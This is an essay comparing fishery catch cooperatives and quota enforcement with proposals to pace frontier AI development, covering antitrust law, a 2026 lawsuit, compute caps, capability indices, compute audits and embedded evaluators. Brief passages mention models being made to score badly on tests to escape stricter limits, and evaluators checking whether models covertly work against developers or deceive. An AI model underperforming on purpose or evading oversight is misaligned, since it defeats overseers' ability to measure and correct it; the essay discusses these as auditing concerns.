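Pacific whiting, or hake, live off the West Coast, and processors turn most of the catch into surimi, the fish paste in imitation crab. Before 1991 the season lasted eight months. Then many factory trawlers, which catch fish and process them on board, arrived from Alaska, and the season shrank to less than three months, according to *Achievements of the Pacific whiting conservation cooperative*, by Sylvia, Munro Mann and Pugmire. By the mid-1990s, the fleets that processed whiting at sea had seasons of 18 to 34 days.

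Two changes prepared the way for an agreement. From 1994, a factory trawler could fish for whiting only if its owner bought permits from other boats. The owners of ten trawlers bought 109 permits, for roughly $1.5 million per trawler. In 1996 the industry negotiated a fixed split of the whiting left after the Makah tribe's allocation. Boats delivering to plants on shore got 42 percent, boats delivering to motherships (ships that process fish but do not catch them) got 24 percent, and factory trawlers got 34 percent. The split ended the race between the three fleets, but boats within each fleet still raced one another.

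Four companies owned all ten factory trawlers. American Seafoods had five, Tyson had three, and Alaska Ocean and Glacier had one each, according to Mundt MacGregor (1997), the law firm that presented their plan to the Justice Department. Congress had just suspended new individual quota programs, so the companies tried a private contract instead. They based each company's percentage mainly on its past catches and allowed members to lease quota to one another. They put full-time observers on their ships, hired an outside firm to track catches, and set penalties for any member that caught more than its share.

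The Pacific Whiting Conservation Cooperative began operating midway through the 1997 season. The next year its members needed only seven ships, and their season lasted 83 days. Surimi output rose from 17.2 to 24 percent of the fish's weight, which meant over 10 million more pounds of food from the same catch. The cooperative also reported catching fewer rockfish by accident, but so did the fleets that were still racing, and the agreement may not have caused the drop.

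Those other fleets had limited licenses and a fixed share of the catch too, yet they went on racing for at least ten years. Sylvia and colleagues attribute this to the number of participants. In 2006 the shore-based fleet had 37 boats and 12 processors, and the mothership fleet had about 24 boats and eight processing ships. The four trawler companies also ran similar businesses and had worked together in Alaska. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Analysis of Components, Elements, and Options for the Harvest Cooperative Alternative* (2010) similarly argues that similar boats can settle their shares privately, while a more varied fleet may need the government to assign each boat a share first.

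### Why the Justice Department did not object

Competitors who agree to divide their output usually risk prosecution under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. *Cooperatives in US fisheries* (Kitts and Edwards, 2003) explains that courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide markets as illegal whatever their effect, and judge less clear-cut agreements by whether they restrain trade unreasonably. Fishermen have had a partial exemption since 1934, but it does not protect a group founded by companies that also process fish. The whiting companies therefore asked the Justice Department in April 1997 whether it would challenge their plan.

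The department replied four weeks later that it would not challenge the agreement. The government already fixed the total catch, so dividing it would not reduce the amount of fish on the market, and less waste might increase the supply of surimi. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Approves Fish Catchers/Processors Proposal* (1997) also notes that whiting made up only about 4 percent of the world's surimi and that manufacturers could use other fish. The companies promised to keep competing in processing and sales. According to Kitts and Edwards, they also had to catch their full allowance, since catching less to raise the price would have invited an investigation.

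AI developers who asked for a similar opinion would have a weaker case. No government has set a total for them to divide, so an agreement to slow down would itself reduce what customers get, at least if customers are paying for steady improvement. The largest developers also have a much larger share of their market than the whiting companies had of theirs.

The developers' case would be stronger if the government set a limit first and they agreed only on how to divide it. They could also argue that customers would gain something in return. Under Larsen and Dean's compute cap, for example, customers would wait longer for better models but could use existing ones more. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh those effects.

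Good intentions would probably not exempt an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In a 1941 case that Kitts and Edwards describe, an association of sardine boat owners in Monterey, California, kept an outsider, Frank Manaka, from selling fish to a local cannery. The judge ruled that claiming to conserve fish did not excuse such an association from antitrust law when no public authority had approved its rules. Kitts and Edwards think the judges in this and similar cases objected mainly to coercion. Developers who cut a rival off from chips or cloud computing until it agreed to slow down could expect the same objection.

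### Congress sets up the pollock cooperatives

The whiting agreement worked so well that companies fishing for pollock in the Bering Sea, some of which also fished for whiting, wanted one too. But regulators had not divided the pollock fleet into closed groups, each with its own share of the catch, so the companies went to Congress.

The American Fisheries Act of 1998 gave 10 percent of the pollock to groups representing Native villages in western Alaska. It divided the rest between boats supplying plants on shore (50 percent), factory trawlers (40 percent) and motherships (10 percent). The law also named the factory trawlers that could take part. The nine companies that controlled all the eligible trawlers formed a cooperative and predicted a productivity gain of 26 percent. In a letter to their lawyer, the Department of Justice (2000) used much the same reasoning as it had for whiting.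 It had no present plan to sue, but reserved the right to do so if the agreement harmed competition.

Eighteen boats that supplied pollock to three motherships formed another cooperative, and the department did not object to that one either. The comparable whiting fleet, with about 24 boats, had failed to agree on one. The two fleets differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests a larger group can reach an agreement if a law has already settled who belongs and how much they have to divide.

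A cooperative remains fragile when newcomers can buy their way in. In late 2006, a factory trawler called the Starbound acquired enough permits to enter the whiting fishery. Sylvia and colleagues expected its arrival to break up the cooperative and restart the race, since any member could leave the agreement. Regulators then barred new boats, at first through the emergency rule of 2007. The cooperative survived, and PWCC now lists the Starbound as one of its members' ten ships. Leal notes in *A fishermen's agreement and co-op in Yaquina Bay roe herring* that private harvest agreements have ended races but sometimes break down.

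### Twenty boats fishing for 77 owners

The salmon fishermen of Chignik, in southwestern Alaska, went further and shared their profits. About 100 people held permits to catch sockeye salmon there. The catch had been worth more than $25 million a year in the late 1980s, but smaller catches and competition from farmed salmon reduced its value to an average of $5 million a year in 2002–2005.

The permit holders first tried to form a cooperative by private contract. The most successful fishermen wanted shares based on past catches, while others wanted equal shares, and the talks failed, according to Knapp, in *The Chignik Salmon Cooperative*. In January 2002 the Alaska Board of Fisheries, which sets the state's fishing rules, offered a way out. A voluntary cooperative could have 0.9 percent of the sockeye catch for each member who joined, as long as it had between 51 and 84 members:

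77 members × 0.9% = 69.3% of the catch

The 22 permit holders who stayed out competed for the other 30.7 percent, an average of 1.4 percent each. They did better per person than the members, at least as measured by catch.

The cooperative hired about 20 of its members to do the fishing. In 2002 those who fished all season each received $47,000 to cover their work and some of their costs, and every member received a dividend of $28,000, whether or not they fished. The crews no longer had to catch the salmon before someone else did, so they could wait for low tide to concentrate the fish in a channel, then take 3,000 to 5,000 in one haul instead of 200 or 300. On days with similar catches, the cooperative used an average of 16 boats, while the competitive fleet had used 46.

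Knapp roughly estimated the savings at two-fifths or more of the value of the catch. Some of the savings was pay that deckhands no longer received, and the fishery probably lost 130 to 150 crew jobs. In a survey after the first season, 70 percent of the permit holders who responded felt positive about the change and 15 percent felt very negative.

Some of the opponents sued, and in 2005 the Alaska Supreme Court struck down the board's rule because state law required permit holders to operate their own boats. The board then tried an emergency rule that, as the court later described it, required each member to make at least ten deliveries a season. A lower court rejected that rule too. The judge found that it departed too far from the state's fishing law for the board to adopt it without the legislature, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Grants State's Request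 for Stay Involving 2005 Cooperative Fishery* (2005). The Supreme Court let the cooperative finish the 2005 season and ended the cooperative the following February.

AI companies could face a similar problem. An agency might approve an agreement it had no legal power to permit, and a court could strike the agreement down after the companies had reorganized their research around it.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

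The cooperatives that lasted had several things in common, and frontier developers have few of them:

| Condition | Whiting and pollock cooperatives | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Four whiting companies, nine pollock companies | About half a dozen |
| Similar businesses | Yes | Partly |
| Closed entry | Yes, through permits or an act of Congress | No |
| A total fixed by the government | Yes, every year | No |
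| Legal cover | Justice Department letters, and a law for pollock | None for an agreement to slow down |

The small number of developers would help, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others could all negotiate together. But they might disagree about what share is fair, because Google can fund its AI work from a large advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling AI.

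The threat of a return to racing is a weaker deterrent in AI than it was in fishing. A whiting company that left its cooperative would have gone back to an expensive derby, whereas a developer that left an agreement might win the race, which would be especially tempting if first place is worth much more than second.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

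The plaintiffs say the agreement largely took shape on September 12, when Amodei published the essay calling for pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. The complaint also cites the July open letter, in which employees mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies agreeing among themselves, which they call a "shortcut". Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous, because the companies would be writing their own safety rules.

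The alleged agreement is probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything, and Altman welcomed federal safety requirements in his reply. But he also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work", and the plaintiffs could use that as evidence that the companies meant to act together. The plaintiffs would then have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult when nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

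Huamani's report appeared the day after the filing, before the companies had responded or the court had ruled. Even a weak case could discourage cooperation, since companies that lose an antitrust suit may have to pay three times the damages. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not remove that risk, because it covers only the department's own enforcement plans and customers can still sue.

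### What Amodei asked for and what the White House offered

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In the September essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to attend talks held under the waiver.

A waiver for conversations would help developers compare safety tests or warn one another about dangerous behavior in their models. It would not necessarily let them agree on how much research each may do, the part of an agreement most like the whiting contract. Congress would probably have to act to allow that, as it did for pollock. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. President Trump also rejected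 calls for regulation.

Eleven days after the lawsuit, all four defendants and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises audits and oversight (reports of the accord call Musk's company xAI). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

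For now the accord has no legal force, so it cannot protect the companies from antitrust law. It also sets no limit on research, which leaves them nothing to divide. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may be a little harsh, since the promises include outside audits. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted. Those evaluators could help check compliance if the companies ever agreed to slow down.

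### Sharing the money instead

Members of the Chignik cooperative did not need to race because they shared the money equally, whoever caught the fish. Developers could try something similar by agreeing that whoever wins the race will give the losers part of its profits.

The contest model from the halibut derby shows how much this might help. Suppose that N developers compete for one prize and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of what they all spend on racing. If the winner must pay every loser the same amount, then

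total spending = (winner's share − each loser's share) × prize × (N − 1) ÷ N

For three developers and a prize of $100 billion, the results are:

| Winner keeps | Each loser gets | All three spend on racing | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | $66.7 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 80% | 10% | $46.7 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 60% | 20% | $26.7 billion | $24.4 billion |
| One third | One third | Nothing | $33.3 billion |

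Even a partial split would save the developers a lot of money. The model does not include the danger of a catastrophe. In Gan's main example, that danger fell sharply when a lottery awarded the prize, and an equal split would work much like a lottery for a company that cares only about its average profit.

Developers could also hold shares in one another. This would reduce spending on the race less than splitting the prize would, because each company's co-owners would bear part of its racing costs. If each developer's owners kept 60 percent of their own company and held 20 percent of each rival, the three would spend about $44 billion on racing, compared with $27 billion if they split the prize in the same proportions. Existing holdings are much more lopsided. Google bought a stake in Anthropic in 2023, and the two have kept competing.

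A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, for example those above 1 percent of the world's economic output. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out the idea in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI. It could also weaken the race by making first place less profitable. In the example above, if the winner gave 60 percent of the prize to the public and nothing to its rivals, developers would have the same incentive to race as if the winner kept 60 percent and paid each rival 20 percent. The public would gain most from this version, but each developer's expected profit would be only $4.4 billion, less than if nobody had signed, so companies would need a reason other than profit to accept it.

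Companies can also withdraw such a promise before it costs them anything. From 2019, OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times their money and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, fewer teams in the race would usually mean less danger. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and in late 2026 it was still competing with all the other leading developers. The promise also offers OpenAI's staff and investors nothing in return for stopping, whereas Chignik's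 cooperative paid members $28,000 to leave their boats in the harbor.

Paying a developer to stop would make the promise more attractive but harder to defend in court. The whiting and pollock companies won approval partly because they kept their sales separate. Developers that shared profits would have less reason to cut prices or improve their products, which antitrust law tries to prevent. A contract could cover only the extra profit from coming first, but that profit would be hard to separate from ordinary income. Such a contract would also do little to slow a company that wanted to be first so that it, rather than a rival, could decide how people use the technology.

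The winner might also refuse to pay. A whiting company that cheated could gain some extra fish, but it would face the same partners next season. The winner of an AI race might owe its rivals tens of billions of dollars and no longer need their cooperation. Exchanging shares would be safer than promising to pay, because developers would make the exchange before anyone knew who would win.

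## How would the limit be set and checked?

The whiting cooperative depended on a government limit on the total catch and a reliable record of what each ship caught. An AI limit would also need someone to set it and someone to check it. Even after decades of practice at both, fishery managers have been badly surprised by nature.

### From a net to a catch limit

A catch limit for Bering Sea crab begins with a survey. Each summer, NOAA Fisheries charters trawlers that tow a net for about half an hour at each of some 375 points on a grid. Scientists count the crab in each haul and scale up:

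estimated stock = (crab per haul ÷ area swept per haul) × total area ÷ share of crab in its path that the net catches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an average haul sweeps 0.05 square kilometers and brings up 100 large males, and that the grounds cover 100,000 square kilometers. If managers assume the net catches half the crabs in its path, they will estimate that there are 400 million large males. If they let boats take a tenth of them, the limit will be 40 million. But if the net actually catches 80 percent, there are only 250 million, and boats that fill the limit will take 16 percent of them.

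Scientists therefore check each survey against earlier surveys and past landings, using a model of how the stock changes:

next year's stock = this year's stock + young crab reaching full size − natural deaths − catch

Federal scientists use the model to work out the most that boats can take without overfishing, and Alaska sets the total allowable catch at or below that amount. The Halibut Commission similarly uses its own longline survey. Its six commissioners, three from each country, then decide how heavily to fish.

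Managers control only the last term in the equation. They have to estimate the others, and natural deaths are especially hard to estimate because nobody sees most of them.

### Ten billion missing crab

Bering Sea snow crab had been under quotas since 2005, with a survey almost every year. The limits for seven seasons show what happened:

| Season | Snow crab limit (million pounds) |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 27.6 |
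| 2019–20 | 34.0 |
| 2020–21 | 45.0 |
| 2021–22 | 5.6 |
| 2022–23 | Closed |
| 2023–24 | Closed |
| 2024–25 | 4.7 |

The limit rose by 63 percent in two years while the stock was collapsing. The pandemic had forced NOAA to cancel the 2020 survey, so managers set that autumn's limit without a new count. The 2021 survey found the stock at a record low, and in October 2022 the state closed the fishery for the first time.

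More than ten billion snow crab had disappeared since 2018. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, government scientists led by Cody Szuwalski linked the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Crab need more food in warmer water, and a large number were crowded into a smaller area, so many probably starved.

Quotas did not cause the collapse and could not have prevented it, but they made the cuts simple to apply. An owner entitled to 1 percent of the limit could catch 450,000 pounds in one season, 56,000 in the next and none in the third, without a new dispute over shares. However, the limit could only be as accurate as the latest survey, and the crab died too quickly for managers' counts to keep up.

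### An index in place of a survey

Regulators could similarly correct AI limits by adjusting the minimum compute shares as they measured what models could do. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring this with a single score, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Some of the tests should be private so that developers cannot prepare for them. Auditors would also need to see results for unreleased models.

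To put different tests on one scale, a statistician can estimate how hard each question is and how able each model is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for mathematics with a standard formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95 percent when it is three units above. Beyond that, improvement hardly changes the score, so the test needs harder questions.

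Such an index can rank models and show whether progress is speeding up. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, with scores for reasoning models rising roughly two to three times as fast as those for other models. But all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no speed-up, though it covered a shorter period. A regulator could have tightened a limit or left it alone, depending on which measure it followed.

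Index scores also have no natural unit. A pound of halibut is the same amount of fish at any point in the season, but going from 130 to 140 on an index may not add as much danger as going from 140 to 150. Halibut managers can compare a catch with what the stock can replace, whereas an index measures only how capable a model is, and regulators would need other evidence to decide how capable a model may safely be.

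One alternative is pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed to limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives another example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Lorica thinks that AI's share of the work of building new models, and how well people can monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

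### When progress outruns the measurement

Snow crab managers set limits that were too high because the stock fell between surveys. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if models improved faster than expected between assessments.

AI progress has recently sped up by at least one measure. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Suppose a regulator had set a limit 0.022 below the best model's loss, expecting developers to take a year to reach it. At the new rate, they would reach it in about seven weeks. The new trend rests on less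 than a year of models from one company, so it could change again, but an annual review of the limit would be too slow.

Testing also involves delays. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. A pacing regulator would most need to track these same abilities.

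A developer could also influence its models' test scores, whereas a halibut crew has little control over what the survey catches. If a high score led to a stricter limit, the developer would have a reason to make its models do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and reviewing how the developer had trained them.

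Another weakness of a limit on finished models is that unused discoveries about AI can accumulate, whereas fish left in the sea may die of other causes, as the snow crab did. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit on loss held their models back. If the regulator then relaxed the limit, or a company broke it, models could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it, but they would prefer one that also slowed the discovery of algorithms. Waiting periods and caps on compute also let progress build up, as AI models or compute that developers could suddenly turn to research.

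Regulators could reduce this danger by raising any limit in small steps. They could also start with a limit below what the evidence seemed to allow, as cautious fishery managers do when a survey is uncertain or missing.

### Checking every pound of halibut

Once the halibut limit is set, the government keeps an account for each quota holder. At least three hours before landing, a crew must normally tell NOAA's enforcement office where and when it will arrive, so that an officer can meet the boat. Only a buyer with a federal permit to receive quota fish may take the catch. The buyer weighs the fish and files an electronic report within six hours, and the system subtracts the weight from the holder's account.

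Crews cannot always stop exactly at their limit, so the rules allow small overruns. If a holder with 4,000 pounds left lands 4,300, the government takes the extra 300 pounds from next year's allowance. Exceeding the remaining allowance by more than 10 percent is a violation, and the holder can lose the value of the excess fish. A holder who catches too little can carry a similar amount forward to the next year.

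Quota holders pay for much of this. The law lets the government charge them up to 3 percent of the value of their catch for running and enforcing the program. Boats and processors split a separate fee for observers, which has been 1.65 percent since 2021. On an annual catch worth $100 million, the two fees would total at most $4.65 million.

The system works best at controlling the catch brought to the dock. The halibut fleet's yearly landings have generally stayed near or below the limit, which derby fleets sometimes exceeded. The Halibut Commission estimated that halibut deaths from lost gear fell by about three-quarters in the first year of quotas, mostly because crews no longer had to set more hooks than they could haul back.

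There is less evidence about fish that crews throw back. Only landed pounds count against the quota, so a crew may be tempted to discard less valuable halibut and save its quota for more valuable ones. The rules forbid discarding halibut of legal size while anyone aboard has quota left for them, but halibut boats carried no government observers until 2013. Since then, observers have sailed on a sample of trips, and since 2018 some boats have carried cameras instead. Boats under 40 feet have generally carried neither.

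British Columbia monitors its boats more closely. Since 2006, every boat that fishes for halibut and other groundfish with hooks has had to carry cameras or an observer. Reviewers compare about a tenth of the recorded hauls, chosen at random, with the skipper's logbook. If the two differ too much, the reviewers can check the rest at the owner's expense. Because skippers don't know which hauls the reviewers will check, they have good reason to log all of them accurately.

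Even landing reports depend on the honesty of the people who file them. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fishing fleets in New England, pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included falsely reporting about 780,000 pounds of fish over roughly four years. He also owned the company that bought the fish, so no independent buyer recorded what his boats brought in. Federal agents uncovered the fraud by posing as people who wanted to buy his business.

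### Counting compute instead of fish

The closest plan for AI is the record-keeping behind Larsen and Dean's compute cap, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would log who ran each job, on which chips and for how long, along with details such as the code and data. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert the hours run on each type into a common unit. Halibut buyers make a simpler conversion when they adjust the weights of fish landed with and without heads to one standard weight.

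AI systems and employees would then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean give an example of the result for a company with no cap:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Other customer work | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Research that does little for capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows both count towards a cap, because answers to customers can become training material for the next model. The company would publish these figures perhaps every two weeks, with any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error.

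It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classified as doing little for capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This resembles the camera reviews in British Columbia. If misclassified projects used a tenth of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If they used only a hundredth, the chance would be about 26 percent. Someone reading the description would still have to recognize the mistake.

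A company in a close race would have a strong motive to misreport. Larsen and Dean say their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown under that pressure. They think that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to get around the rules.

How good that is depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than a 15 percent cap allows. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be less than 16 percent. No developer has yet tested the estimate under a binding cap. Larsen and Dean published the plan quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

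According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor must establish that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and that there is no other compute it can't see. A halibut officer similarly needs accurate scales and some assurance that the crew didn't land fish elsewhere. Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule, including a waiting period, needs both checks, since a company could otherwise use a restricted model on chips that nobody was watching.

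Independent records would help with the second check. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a record of how many it supplied, much as a registered buyer has a record of the fish. But Google designs chips, runs data centers and trains frontier models itself, so auditors would have no outside records to compare for much of its compute. The Rafael case suggests that auditors should look especially carefully at such companies.

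False reports should also carry a penalty. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real legal liability. They expect the move to make chief executives and boards check their companies' figures more carefully.

### Why research is harder to sort than fish

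A regulator can weigh a halibut catch without knowing what the crew plans to do with it, but an AI experiment has no fixed amount of "capability" or "safety" to measure. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may prevent accidents and also make the model more useful for research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix capability and safety. A company's staff will also usually understand a project better than the regulator does.

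Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly what improves capabilities. They reduce the task by ignoring work that uses very little compute, since misclassifying it hardly changes the totals. This is sensible for a cap on compute, but an idea that took little compute to find can still matter a great deal.

Publishing safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, avoids some of these judgments. The group thinks another approach could work about as well. Auditors would confirm that a project was safety research and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's best models. Regulators could then adjust the required amount of safety research to account for that improvement. The estimate would be much more like a fish stock assessment than the weight of a catch, and similarly open to error and dispute.

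### Outsiders with company laptops

Compute audits and safety assessments require people with inside access to a company. By October 15, Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools.

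METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. METR has already independently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the AI company involved in July's hacking incident with OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

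These evaluators could eventually audit compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

OpenAI has followed, though only part of the way. Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September. In November the company announced a pilot with four organizations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

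| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

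The access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each evaluator gets the access that it and OpenAI agree it needs for its task. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. None of the four main tasks is to check how OpenAI divides its compute.

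*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but finds that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Under the publication terms it quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

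When Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that is a weaker promise than giving them employee-like access. Amodei wants a law requiring frontier developers to give such access. This is the third of the five principles for legislation discussed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Evaluators would need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. The pounds in a halibut landing report come off the holder's account, but an unfavorable report from an embedded evaluator does not yet reduce how much research a company may do.

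It also matters who chooses the evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own. Until 2013, many medium-sized groundfish boats off Alaska had to carry an observer for 30 percent of their fishing days, but their owners could largely choose which trips to have observed. Those trips might not have been typical, so the government began selecting trips at random and hiring the observers itself, with money from a fee on the catch.

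## What about developers outside the scheme?

Embedded evaluators can check only the companies that let them in. A developer in another country may refuse, and so may anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Fishery managers face the same problem wherever fish cross borders. Quotas let halibut crews slow down partly because nobody else could legally take the fish they left in the water.

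### Two countries and one halibut stock

The United States and Canada jointly set halibut limits for separate stretches of the coast under a treaty they first signed in 1923, and each country divides its own share however it likes. This let Canada end its race four years before Alaska did. A Canadian owner who waited for better weather lost no fish to the Alaskans, because Alaskans had no right to fish in Canadian waters.

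Few international fisheries are as easy to manage as the halibut fishery. Only two governments have to agree, and almost the whole fishery lies within 200 miles of their coasts, so no third country's fleet can start fishing there. The two countries also only had to agree on how much halibut each could take, not on whether to use individual quotas, licenses or derbies.

### Mackerel and seven governments

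Mackerel in the northeast Atlantic swim through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. Russian boats catch them too, mainly in international waters. Most of these governments ask the same scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), how much their boats can safely take in total. But they have not agreed on how to divide that total, so each declares its own quota. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), catches since 2010 have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 percent.

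| Year | Advised limit (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 852,000 | 1,199,000 | 1,083,000 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,047,000 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,057,000 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 755,000 (forecast) | 31% |

The fleets as a whole roughly kept to their quotas, but the quotas added up to far more than the advised catch. From 2010 to 2024, the total catch never exceeded the sum of the declared quotas by more than about 4 percent, so cheating by boats does not explain the excess.

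Part of the trouble is that the mackerel spread into Icelandic waters. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008. Shares based on past catches would have given Iceland almost nothing, while shares based on where the fish now swam would have taken mackerel from countries that had fished for it for decades.

The latest dispute began in September 2025, when ICES advised a mackerel catch limit of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 77 percent below the expected catch for 2025. The EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in international waters there, to follow the advice. Most members refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice*. So the governments disagreed about the total catch as well as how to divide it.

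In December the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a mackerel catch limit of 299,010 tonnes without the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* puts this at 72 percent above the advised limit. ICES had listed the figure as one of several alternatives, with a 57 percent chance that the spawning stock would be below its danger level in 2027. The chance was 50 percent under the advised limit and still 39 percent with no fishing at all.

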